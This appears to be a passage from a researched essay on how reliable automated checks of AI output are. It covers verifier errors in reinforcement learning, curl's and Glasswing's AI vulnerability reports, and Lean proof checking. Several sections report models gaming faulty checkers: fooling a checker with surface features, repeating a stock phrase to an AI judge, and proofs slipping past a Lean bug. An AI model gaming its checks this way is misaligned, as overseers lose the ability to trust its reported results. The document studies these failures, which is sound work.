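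The false accept rate at the start of training did not predict how much a checker's mistakes would harm the model. In another test, the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, and accuracy levelled off. The researchers then halved the range of accepted errors by allowing only those on one side of the right answer. This checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but the model ended up worse, probably because the rewards pushed it to guess consistently too high or too low. A firm that chose between these two checkers by their measured error rates would have picked the more harmful one.

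False rejections did much less damage. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, and the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. Egashira and colleagues found that using a perfect checker at every tenth training step was enough to undo most of the levelling off, but preventing a collapse required using one at every second step. In most cases, the model still produced the feature that fooled the faulty checker, alongside correct arithmetic.

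Faults that nobody planted can have the same effect. In an experiment by Zhao and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi describe, a model trained against an AI judge ended up giving the same stock phrase, which contained no answer, 94% of the time. But models do not always learn to exploit a faulty check. Zhang trained a model on MBPP's original tests, which inflated its rewards by about eight percentage points. Accuracy on other problems stayed the same, and over 800 training steps the model did not start producing more of the errors that the tests miss.

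It is less clear whether a check also gets worse during training simply because the model improves. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that it would, but they compared finished models and did not train any. Gupta and Joshi regard the idea as mostly a hypothesis for checkers that use an answer key. The evidence is stronger where the model's own majority answer serves as the key. In one such run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the rewards kept rising, so training would have looked successful from the rewards alone.

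Researchers have mostly tested each defence against one kind of error. Li and colleagues retrained an AI judge on the tricks that models had found, which cut the average number of wrong acceptances in a training run from 655 to 42. A fresh search then found new tricks that worked on the retrained judges between 9% and 31% of the time. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the survey's 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

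### Combining weak checks

Combining many different weak checks might work better than relying on one. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) describes Weaver, a system first released in 2025 that combines 33 reward models and AI judges. Weaver estimates each check's accuracy without an answer key, using how often the checks agree. If two checks make their mistakes independently, how often they agree depends only on how accurate each one is and on the base rate of correct answers. The 33 checks form hundreds of pairs, enough to estimate every check's accuracy. Weaver needs correct answers for only about 1% of the questions, to estimate the base rate. It then gives more weight to the more accurate checks and picks the candidate most likely to be right.

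The researchers generated 100 answers per question with Llama 3.3 70B and compared several ways of choosing one.

| Method | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, no check | 78.0% | 42.9% | 68.4% |
| Majority vote | 83.0% | 47.4% | 72.2% |
| Unweighted average of ten reward models | 75.4% | 41.3% | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 87.7% |
| Perfect choice | 98.6% | 81.0% | 91.9% |

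On average, Weaver closed about four fifths of the gap between majority voting and a perfect choice. An unweighted average of the checks did worse than majority voting, so most of the benefit came from weighting each check by how far it could be trusted. Running all 33 checks takes a lot of computing, but Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a small model to imitate the combined score, and it kept about 98% of the accuracy with a tiny fraction of the computing.

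Shared errors limit this approach too. Two checks that make the same mistakes often agree, and a method that assumes independence treats their agreement as evidence of accuracy. The gains shrank as the researchers added more checks, because the extra ones tended to fail on the same hard questions. Weaver also performed poorly on a set of olympiad-style problems where few of the candidates were correct.

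Weaver's success may not carry over to every set of questions. Iyengar found that choosing answers by Weaver's combined score succeeded 86–93% of the time on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for the AI judges. On GPQA it succeeded only about 43% of the time, less than the 46–49% from a single verdict by one judge. He used a larger set of GPQA questions, with answers from an older Llama model, so his result does not directly contradict the table. Still, anyone who wants to use a combined check should first try it on a sample of their own questions with known answers.

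### From benchmarks to open-ended work

These experiments are good evidence that the mechanisms exist, because the researchers knew the right answers and could change one thing at a time. The error rates are a poor guide to current systems, because most of the models date from 2025 or earlier and the tasks are short, with a single right answer or a fixed set of tests.

Longer tasks leave more for a check to miss. METR had maintainers review AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests and found about half unfit to merge, even though the projects' own fixes for those issues averaged only about 17 lines. Tests can also be too strict for open-ended work. OpenAI points out in *Separating signal from noise* that developers write the tests in such benchmarks to confirm one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that is just as good.

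A system that searches for weaknesses in a checker will also find more than ordinary mistakes reveal. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit by Rajan in which an automated attacker looked for wrong changes that would still pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. It found one for 18.4% of the sampled tasks in a single attempt and for 28.5% when it could keep trying. An error rate measured on honest attempts therefore doesn't show how often the same tests would wrongly pass the work of a model that had learned to look for gaps.

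For work such as medical advice or writing, developers often give an AI judge a *rubric*, a list of points that a good answer should cover. Mahmoud and colleagues, also in the survey, trained models this way on medical questions. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited points that were undeserved grew from 39% to 65% during training. A strong judge prevented that growth. But when other AI judges compared answers without the rubric, on 78% of the questions they still preferred the model's answers from before this training. The strong judge applied the rubric more accurately, but the rubric left out things that made the answers good.

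In open-ended work, even the standard that researchers treat as the truth can be fooled. Liu and colleagues trained models against AI judges and used a stronger "gold" judge to measure whether the models had really improved. A model trained against judges that reason before giving a verdict learned to produce answers that fooled the gold judge too, and it won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. Creative writing has no answer key that could have exposed the problem, as one would have in mathematics.

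## Records from the search for software vulnerabilities

Claims about software security can often be checked directly, because anyone with a copy of a program can test a suspected flaw in it. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets an outsider make a program do something its owner wants to prevent, such as revealing another user's data. The best evidence for one is a *reproducer*, which is an input, the exact version of the program, and instructions for running them together. The recipient runs the program on an isolated machine and checks whether it crashes or crosses a security boundary. Some testing tools stop a program as soon as it accesses memory it isn't allowed to use. To check for a leak between accounts, a tester can put a made-up secret in one account and see whether it appears in another.

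A false claim rarely survives this test, since a persuasive report cannot make a sound program crash. Other people can repeat the test. In October 2026, the project behind curl, a program and software library for transferring data over the internet, fixed one of its worst vulnerabilities in a long time. The flaw let curl keep using a piece of memory after releasing it. Stenberg (2026), in *A UAF turned RCE*, recommends the original report partly because it came with a packaged test environment that reproduces the problem.

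In *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, the security researcher Thomas Ptacek (2026) bases a forecast on this tolerance for false positives. He argues that AI agents are unusually well suited to finding vulnerabilities. Models have been trained on vast amounts of source code and every documented type of flaw, so they can search for places where a known type occurs and an outsider's input can reach it. Each attempt either works or fails, and an agent never gets bored, so it can keep searching while easily run tests discard its failures.

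Ptacek describes how Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, uses a model to find vulnerabilities. Carlini gives the model the same request once for every source file in a project, so that each attempt starts from a different place. He then gives each resulting report back to the model and asks it to verify the claim. Ptacek puts the success rate of the whole process at almost 100%. How far that result carries over to other projects depends on how the model verifies the reports. The check is nearly decisive if the model builds and runs a test, but it is only another AI judgment if the model just rereads the code.

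Other researchers Ptacek consulted agreed with the direction of his forecast but questioned how far the change would go. One expected layered defences to keep making working attacks difficult even after flaws became easy to find. Another doubted that agents could work out techniques that nobody has written down.

### Flaws that a test run cannot settle

A reproducer shows that an input has a certain effect, but somebody still has to decide whether the effect is a vulnerability. Suppose an online shop accepts the same voucher twice. A tester can demonstrate this in a minute, but whether it is an error depends on the shop's rules, which may not appear in the code. The same is true of most business logic errors, where the program does what its programmers wrote but not what the business wanted.

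Severity is also a matter of judgement, because it depends on how people use the software and what an attacker would gain. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared how Anthropic's model Claude and the *maintainers*, the people who look after each project's code, rated the same flaws. Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity suspects that instructions written by an expert on severity would bring Claude's ratings closer to the maintainers'.

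AI agents can also produce reports that are true but hardly matter. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) complains of models that combine curl's many options in ways no real application would. The reproducer works because the program does misbehave, but fixing the problem protects nobody.

### The curl record

Daniel Stenberg, the founder and lead developer of curl, has published figures on its security reports for years. He estimates that perhaps thirty billion copies of curl exist. In April 2019 the project began paying rewards for vulnerabilities, and it paid a little over $100,000 for 87 confirmed ones. In most of those years, more than 15% of reports described a real vulnerability. Stenberg recounts in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the share fell below 5% in 2025, and the project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026.

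Many of the bad reports came from AI systems and looked like good evidence. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, analyzes one that named a function curl doesn't have and included a made-up debugging session for a crash that never happened. A written account of a test is only a claim until someone repeats the test. The reporter left that to the maintainers, although a test run would have exposed the report immediately.

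The quality of reports then recovered quickly. From March 2026, 15–16% of reports described a real vulnerability, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), although almost all reporters were now using AI. By October, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that invented reports had practically disappeared. Building a reproducer, previously a difficult part of a reporter's work, now took a prompt or two.

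| Period | Volume of reports | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Less than half the 2025 rate | Above 15% |
| 2025 | Three or four a week by September | Below 5% |
| Spring 2026 | About twice the 2025 rate | 15–16% |

The recovery did not reduce the maintainers' work. Of every 100 reports in 2025, at least 95 did not describe a vulnerability. In spring 2026, the project received about 200 reports in the time it had taken to receive 100 in 2025, and roughly 31 of them described vulnerabilities while 169 did not. Precision had tripled, but the number of false positives had risen by about three quarters. Many of the 169 described ordinary bugs. Stenberg estimates that such reports made up about 43% of the total for most of 2026, so more than half of all reports identified something worth fixing.

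It is hard to say how much of the recovery came from better models. Within a few weeks, curl stopped paying for reports, moved its reporting to another website and moved it back, while the models were also improving. Removing the rewards may have driven away people who sent in anything that might earn money. But maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend, which suggests that better models account for much of curl's recovery.

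The percentages also depend on the curl team's verdicts, which nobody can check against an answer key. If the team wrongly dismissed a report of a real vulnerability, that report would count as a false positive unless someone found the flaw again.

### Two scans of curl by Anthropic's models

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too good at finding vulnerabilities to release publicly. Someone with access used it to scan curl's 176,000 lines of code, and the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team agreed that one was a vulnerability, of low severity (Stenberg, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, 2026). Of the other four, one was an ordinary bug and three were shortcomings that curl's documentation already described.

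According to the report's note on method, the model had verified each finding against the source code. Even a test run might not have helped with the three documented shortcomings, because the behaviour was real and the model had misjudged what curl guarantees its users.

One in five is a poor estimate of the model's precision, since the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 70%. The scan is also weak evidence about whether Mythos was better than its rivals. Earlier AI tools had led to more fixes, between 200 and 300 in the previous eight to ten months, so Stenberg concluded that the excitement was mostly marketing. But he acknowledges that those tools had reached the easier bugs first.

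A larger test came in November, after curl joined OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that scans open-source projects and sends them findings that no human has reviewed. The first delivery contained 45 claimed vulnerabilities with reproducers. Stenberg (2026) gives the team's verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
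| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the 45 reports, 41 correctly identified a problem in the code, a precision of 91%, but precision was 11% for the claim that the problem was a vulnerability. The reproducers were good evidence that a problem existed but little evidence that it was a vulnerability, which is what the scanner claimed. The reports would suit a project that wants to fix every bug, but not a team that must treat each report as a possible emergency.

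The 11% is below the average for curl's reports in 2026, but 45 reports are too few to rule out chance, and the team had recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. The completely wrong report described curl's correct behaviour as the flaw and proposed a change that would have created the vulnerability it reported.

### Glasswing's figures

Mythos's results on curl cover one heavily examined project, but Anthropic has published figures for many more from Project Glasswing, which it launched in April 2026 to find flaws in important software before attackers do. About 50 partner organisations used Mythos on their own code, and Anthropic used it on more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives these figures for the open-source projects.

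| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| All findings, as estimated by Mythos | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by Mythos | 6,202 |
| Of those, assessed by people | 1,752 |
| Of those assessed, valid | 1,587 (90.6%) |
| Of those assessed, confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 (62.4%) |

Six independent security firms did most of the assessments, and Anthropic did a few itself. They reproduced each problem and rated its severity again, which is a much better check than asking the model whether it is sure. But Mythos had rated all 1,752 of the assessed findings high or critical, so the 90.6% does not apply to the other 16,800 or so, which it rated medium or low.

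Anthropic also did not describe the 1,752 already assessed as a random sample of the 6,202. Its projection that nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 would prove to be high or critical assumes that the 4,450 still waiting would be confirmed at the same rate. If reviewers had started with the clearest cases and the rest were high or critical only half as often, the total would be about 2,500.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines the true positive rate as the share of firm-reviewed findings that are real, including duplicates and problems that maintainers decline to fix. This rate is a fair measure of whether the model invents flaws, but a poor measure of how much maintainers gain from the reports, because a second report of a known flaw is of little use to them.

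By September the total had grown to 26,153, and Garrity calculated from Anthropic's public ledger that fewer than 10% of the findings had reached a maintainer. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) put the total at 37,966, with 217 marked as fixed. VulnCheck, Garrity's employer, questioned how the true positive rate could have risen to 94.2% when the ledger listed 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings.

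Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked the criticism against Anthropic's dashboard and found that some of it rested on a misreading. The 94.2% applied only to the 6,376 findings that outside firms had reviewed, about 17% of the total, and duplicates counted as valid by definition. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers, or 13% of the total. It counted 629 as patched, a count that included fixes by maintainers who had never replied to the report. Cornelißen notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and advertised its products in the same article. He runs a small AI bug-finding service, so he has a commercial interest too.

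A shortage of people to review, report and repair the flaws explains the low number of fixes, which isn't evidence that the findings were false. Garrity also points out that attackers have used only 2 of the 442 published vulnerabilities he credits to Anthropic. This gives some indication of how useful the vulnerabilities have been to attackers so far, but even a serious flaw may never be attacked if someone finds and fixes it early.

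The security expert Bruce Schneier raised a different objection in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026). He welcomed the discovery of so many flaws but found the data "fishy", and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details and asking people to trust it. Anthropic had a reason to withhold them, since publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. Its ledger partly addresses the objection. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a *hash*, a short code computed from the full description, and reveals the description after the maintainers have had time to respond. Anyone can then recompute the hash to confirm that nobody altered the description. However, the hash does not show that the finding is correct, and outsiders cannot test the finding until the description appears.

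Outsiders have even less evidence about the partners' own software. In October, Anthropic announced at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities from Glasswing between April and July, and 5,500 more from open-source scanning. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its count relies on survey data from some of the partners. The partners can run any test on their own code, so the figure may well be right, but outsiders can't check it or see what each partner meant by "verified".

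### Who pays for checking

A finder who tests a claim before reporting it uses some computing time and discards the claims that fail. If the finder skips the test, the maintainer has to do it, usually knowing less about how the claim arose. Stenberg says that each report to curl takes hours to days to handle, and that better-written reports take longer. He quotes an estimate from Contrast Security, a security company, for a scan of one large business application. The scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, or about $36 per finding, compared with nine cents to generate each one. Automatic tests could remove some of those findings before anyone read them, but somebody would have to build and run the tests.

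The finder and the maintainer also face different incentives. For someone hoping for a reward, the benefit B of a correct report is the payment, and the harm C of a wrong one is almost nothing. The threshold C / (B + C) is then close to zero, so even a report that is very unlikely to be right is worth sending. The maintainers bear most of the harm from wrong reports. curl responded by removing the payment. Stenberg also considered charging a small fee for each report, which would have raised C for the sender. He rejected the idea because international payments are a burden and a fee would deter some people with real findings.

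Better reports created a different problem, which was the amount of work they required. In spring 2026, Stenberg spent almost all his days on security reports, and his wife expressed concern about his hours. During one week in October, the project received about ten new reports a day, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. Each real vulnerability needs a fix, a public explanation and a search for when the mistake entered the code, so even a perfect filter for false claims would have left much of this work.

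The curl team responded by making all reports of low and medium severity public so that more people could help. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers longer to exploit those flaws before a fix is released, which puts curl's users at greater risk. He would have liked to dismiss the least serious reports, but someone else could then register them as official vulnerabilities through an appeals process, and the team would have to deal with them anyway.

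Anthropic first paid for the checking itself. By October it had more than 29,000 candidates from open-source projects and had reviewed about 6,000 by hand. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes human validation as the bottleneck. OSS Scanner avoids this bottleneck by sending reports straight to the projects. Maintainers have to sign up, which makes this quite different from the flood of reports in 2025, but they still have to check the reports themselves. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page recommends the service only to those who can already keep up with verified serious reports. After the first 45 reports, Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial.

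Maintainers have a lighter burden when the people who report vulnerabilities do more of the work. Engineers at the security firm Aisle used AI tools on curl for about a year, which led to 35 published vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person has found. Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, has only praise for the engineers. Skilled people were behind the findings, and Aisle's employees also wrote several dozen changes to curl's code.

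Companies that scan their own software both pay for the checking and benefit from it. Anthropic reported that business customers used one of its models to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, while open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious ones it had reported to them. The two groups of flaws differ too much for a direct comparison, but Anthropic attributes much of the gap to businesses repairing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers.

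### After a flaw is confirmed

Confirming a flaw shows that it exists but gives little evidence about how many others remain in the code. When Mythos scanned curl in May, it found one vulnerability. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that the next release fixed 18, including one that had been in the code for 25 years.

Nobody can tell from field records what share of the flaws a tool misses, because the total number is unknown. Reports may fall because the code has become safer, or because the people and tools examining it have found everything they know how to look for. Repeated scans with different tools help to distinguish the two, and such scans of curl have kept finding more flaws.

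The test that confirms a flaw is weaker evidence that the flaw has been fixed. Running the reproducer again after a maintainer changes the code shows only that this particular input no longer causes harm. A slightly different input might still get through, or a neighbouring function might contain the same mistake. Markovic (2026), in *Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next*, reports that a growing share of security fixes later turn out to be incomplete or possible to bypass. Stenberg sees people using AI to search for such gaps as soon as curl announces a set of fixes, which is one reason he wants more people to review each fix before release.

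AI-written patches need the same scrutiny. Some of those that came with the 45 reports were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to analyse the problem and write the fix. Applying patches automatically can be dangerous, since the one in the backwards report would have replaced safe code with unsafe code. A maintainer can run the project's existing tests on a patch, but METR's review of AI-written code changes found that work that passes such tests can still be wrong. Establishing that no input can trigger a certain kind of flaw requires a proof.

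## Records from machine-checked mathematics and software

A proof assistant, which checks formal proofs step by step, accepts wrong candidates less often than most other checks on AI output. Mathematicians use proof assistants for theorems, and engineers use them to show that a program cannot fail in a particular way. Much of the recent AI work uses Lean, a proof assistant with a large shared library of definitions and proved theorems.

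Checking a proof in Lean takes four steps. First, somebody writes the theorem in Lean's formal language, where every term has an exact definition. Second, a person or an AI system writes a proof, usually as a series of short commands called *tactics*, such as an instruction to simplify an equation. Third, Lean's outer layers carry out the commands and assemble a proof with every step spelled out. Fourth, a small program called the *kernel* checks this proof and, whoever wrote it, accepts it only if each step follows by a fixed rule from definitions, axioms or theorems the kernel has already accepted.

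A formal version of the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even might say that if a = 2j and b = 2k, then there is a whole number m such that a + b = 2m. To prove it, an AI system has to name m and derive the equation. If it first proposes m = jk, it has to derive 2j + 2k = 2jk, which is false when j is 1 and k is 2, so no valid derivation exists and the kernel rejects the attempt. If the system proposes m = j + k after a thousand such failures, the equation follows from the rule for multiplying out brackets. The accepted proof is as good as it would have been on the first attempt, and the failures used only computing time.

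If the false accept rate is practically zero, the earlier formula gives a precision of practically 100%, even if only one proof in a thousand is right. This is why Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers writing proofs one of the best uses for language models. A rejected proof is only weak evidence that the theorem is false, though, since a better proof may exist.

### What the kernel does not check

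The kernel checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement. People have to make sure that the statement means what they intended. Suppose someone writing the theorem about even numbers leaves out a 2, so that the conclusion reads "there is a whole number m such that a + b = m". This is true of any two whole numbers, because m can be a + b. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, but the theorem no longer shows that the sum is even.

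*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a flawed problem in CombiBench, a benchmark of combinatorics problems. The problem involved the smallest number N of steps after which a pattern repeats. The formal version expressed "smallest" by assuming that the pattern does not repeat after any smaller number of steps. But zero is a smaller number, and every pattern matches itself after zero steps, so no pattern can satisfy the assumption. Because any claim about patterns that cannot exist is true, a solver could prove either the stated conclusion or its opposite from this assumption without doing any combinatorics.

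Some mistakes come from Lean's conventions. Lean gives every arithmetic expression a value, so 2 / 0 equals 0, and 2 − 3 also equals 0 in the natural numbers, which cannot be negative. The textbook identity (a − b) + b = a therefore fails in Lean for the natural numbers a = 2 and b = 3, because the left side equals 3.

A false statement does limited harm because it has no proof, and repeated failures to prove it may lead someone to reread it. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous because it is easier to prove than the intended one. In 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, solved Problem 124 from a database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. As Ammanamanchi and colleagues recount, the formal version was weaker than the problem Erdős intended, and nobody had noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. A surprisingly short proof is a good reason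 to recheck the statement.

### Errors in formal benchmarks

To find out how common such errors are, Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers over five Lean benchmarks in 13 released versions.

| Benchmark | Versions | Problems | Findings | Proven defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 2 | 5,985 | 3,463 | 147 |
| ProverBench | 1 | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| ProofNet | 2 | 742 | 149 | 6 |
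| miniF2F | 7 | 3,166 | 773 | 36 |
| CombiBench | 1 | 100 | 78 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 10,318 | 4,833 | 398 |

Most findings are only warnings, for example that a statement divides by something without ruling out zero. The 398 proven defects come with evidence that a machine can verify, such as a counterexample. Half of these defects arise because ProverBench declared 199 of its problems as axioms. Lean accepts an axiom without proof, so a solver could "prove" such a problem by citing it.

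Neither total gives an error rate, because the versions overlap and one problem can produce several findings. The full FormalMath release had 141 proven defects among 5,560 problems, or about one for every 40. The number of misstated problems could be much higher, since these checkers cannot compare the formal statement with the original question.

An AI model can make that comparison, but it raises many false alarms. On 92 already labeled problems, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were right. That may be acceptable for a first screening, because a person only has to reread one statement to check each false alarm.

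Bad problem statements make AI provers' scores too low in some cases and too high in others. The researchers corrected 20 problems that were impossible as written, on which two provers had scored zero. One prover then solved three of them and the other solved two. Pass rates fell when the researchers tested provers on a version of ProofNet in which people had repaired statements that were too weak.

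### Translating questions automatically

Most questions are not written in formal language, so they and their answers must be translated before Lean can check them. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this to train models on mathematics problems without an answer key. The model answers each problem eight times, and the system takes the most common answer. It then translates the problem and that answer into Lean, checks the translation for consistency, and looks for a proof. If it finds one, the attempts that gave that answer earn a reward.

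The answers the Lean system accepted were right 84.5% of the time, and it accepted 88.0% of the correct ones. An AI judge had a precision of 75.9% and accepted 96.1% of the correct answers. For every 100 correct answers checked, the Lean system would accept about 16 wrong ones, roughly half the judge's 30. Its precision would still fall short of the 89% threshold in the earlier example. Chen and colleagues attribute the errors to the steps before the proof, such as translation, and not to Lean's logic.

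Gupta and Joshi cite this result and the benchmark audit as evidence that formal proofs are also subject to checker errors. The system was still accurate enough for training. Across three models, average scores on nine benchmarks came within 0.4 percentage points of those from training with an answer key. But when the system found no proof, rewarding the most common answer anyway cut the average for Qwen2.5-7B from 43.9% to 34.2%, because the model then learned from answers that had failed the check.

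### Proofs that never reached the kernel

In 2025 a weakness in Lean's outer layers let through at least three invalid proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained with reinforcement learning to write Lean proofs. The proofs used *apply?*, a tactic that searches for a useful next step and leaves a gap in the proof. Lean normally warns about the gap, but in versions before 4.20.0 a second error in the same proof could suppress the warning. Lean then reported success even though the theorem had never passed the kernel.

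In GasStationManager's *A more robust RL pipeline?* (2025), a discussion on the Lean community's forum, Jason Rute explained that rechecking with the kernel did not help because, if Lean has silently dropped the theorem, the kernel finds no errors in what is left. He blamed the researchers' trust in the outer layers and proposed also checking that the finished file still contains the original theorem and relies only on permitted axioms.

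Ammanamanchi and colleagues treat the case as an example of a model learning to exploit a faulty check during reinforcement learning. Rute was less sure that the model had deliberately found a trick. Nobody in the discussion had seen its reasoning, and it may have treated the step as legitimate, though the reward would have been the same either way.

Lean's developers fixed the bug, and the community later released a stricter checking tool called comparator. It allows only a conservative set of axioms and forbids tactics such as *native_decide*, which lets Lean's compiler check a calculation instead of the kernel. Known compiler bugs have made it possible to prove a contradiction this way, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend the tool but warn that it does not cover every weakness, citing the *apply?* bug as an example.

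To protect against undiscovered flaws in the checker, GasStationManager suggested planting theorems known to be false among the training problems. An accepted proof of one would expose a fault in the checker, much as a negative control exposes a faulty experiment. However, a model may not attempt a theorem that is obviously false, and if developers discard every model caught this way, the remaining models may be those that avoid planted theorems and exploit the same fault elsewhere.

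Having an AI model read the proofs was no substitute. When GasStationManager gave OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 one of the faulty proofs, both noticed the gap, but both also rejected a valid proof by the model that wrote the faulty one because they couldn't follow its tactics.

### Major theorems and proofs in prose

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long and took months to verify. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* announced the first complete computer-checked proof, which Claude wrote largely on its own in 11 days. The proof contains 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

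People can trust the result without reading those lines if they confirm that the final statement is Fermat's, that the proof adds no improper axioms, and that the kernel checked it. The statement fits on one line and involves only whole numbers, addition and powers. Trying to prove it might also expose a mistake in how it was written. If the author forgot the word "positive", for example, the statement would be false, because 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ, and Claude could not have proved it.

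Misstated intermediate theorems cannot make the final theorem false either, because the kernel checks what follows from each theorem as written. If one is too weak, the next step fails. But a mathematician who wants to use one of the 29,500 theorems for another purpose has to read its statement first.

Other results need more human checking of the statement. OpenAI's disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which Sophie Huiberts described in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026), also passed Lean. The conjecture held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. Someone has to confirm that the formal definitions of a polyhedron, its dimension and the length of a path match the usual ones, and that "short" is defined as in the conjecture. Checking these definitions is still far less work than checking the whole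 argument.

When a proof is in prose, experts also have to check the steps that a kernel would check in a formal proof. In *Gödel Test* (2025), Moran Feldman and Amin Karbasi gave GPT-5 five problems in combinatorial optimization based on simple conjectures that nobody had proved. They supplied one or two related papers for each problem, withheld their own conjectures, and examined the model's arguments in detail. GPT-5 came close to a correct solution on the three easier problems. It failed on the fourth, which required combining ideas from two papers. On the fifth it proposed the algorithm the researchers had in mind but could not prove that it worked.

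A nearly correct prose proof takes an expert a lot of time to check, because they have to find the mistake and decide whether it can be repaired. If reading one attempt takes an hour, reading a thousand failed attempts would take about half a working year, whereas Lean can reject them without anyone reading them. AI judges could do some of the reading, but they would make errors at the rates they have shown on other mathematical answers.

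Expert readers have one advantage over a formal check, which is that they can recognize a valid result they did not expect. On the second problem, GPT-5 derived a different guarantee from the one Feldman and Karbasi had conjectured. They checked it and found that it was valid and their conjecture was wrong. A formal check of the guarantee they expected would have reported only a failure.

### Proofs about software

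In formal verification of software, the statement to prove is a *specification*, a precise description of what a program must or must not do. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest recent project, a collaboration with the startup Theorem. Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such work used to take experts years. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel, for example, took 20 person-years.

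The project started from existing tests in Google's OSS-Fuzz, which feeds large numbers of generated inputs to open-source libraries through small test programs and watches for crashes. Claude turned 239 of these tests into proofs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each proof concerns whether the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on any input under 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so nobody could test them all. The claim that no such input causes a crash comes with a proof that a machine can check, so Dijkstra's objection to testing does not apply.

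The guarantee has limits:

- It covers only the code that a given test program reaches, running in a single thread.
- It assumes a formal model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system, so a fault in real hardware, or a difference between the model and the machine, falls outside it.
- Claude had to repair some of the libraries before it could prove anything about them, including bugs that had escaped detection for years. Anyone still running the old version of one of those libraries has no guarantee.

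Never crashing is also a narrow property. A compression library could return the wrong file every time without crashing, and the online shop that accepts a voucher twice would also satisfy the property. A proof that a program never crashes rules out an important class of vulnerabilities, but it doesn't show that the program is correct or secure.

When an AI system writes the specification along with the code and the proof, the result may guarantee nothing. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) separates three questions about such code: whether the verifier accepts the proof, whether the proof refers to a specification, and whether the specification captures the requirement. One of its examples is Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, where programmers state what code guarantees in "ensures" clauses. Code with no such clause has no stated guarantee about its result and can pass easily.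 The paper proposes automatically checking that at least one of these clauses uses a term from a separate specification. This catches missing guarantees but not empty ones, because someone could define the term so that it is always true.

Writing new software inside a proof assistant avoids translating an existing program into a formal model. In *log who watches the watchers*, kirancodes describes how ten AI agents built and proved a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean. GasStationManager points out that anyone who runs such a program has to trust Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. Keles (2026) is very optimistic about formal verification, but says in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that hearing a system is "formally verified" gives him little confidence in it, because people mean so many different things by the phrase.

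AI systems can therefore get almost any number of proofs wrong without harm, but the kernel doesn't protect against a wrong specification. Kleppmann expects the difficulty to move from writing proofs to writing specifications. An engineer can easily look for some specification mistakes by trying to prove a contradiction from the assumptions, which should be impossible, or by putting a known bug back into the program and checking whether the proof still succeeds. If it does, the specification doesn't cover that bug. The assumptions for the collision-avoidance software that Cook examined were consistent but did not describe how aircraft fly. Neither test would have exposed this problem, and finding it took someone who knew about flying.

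## Records from the screening of compounds and materials

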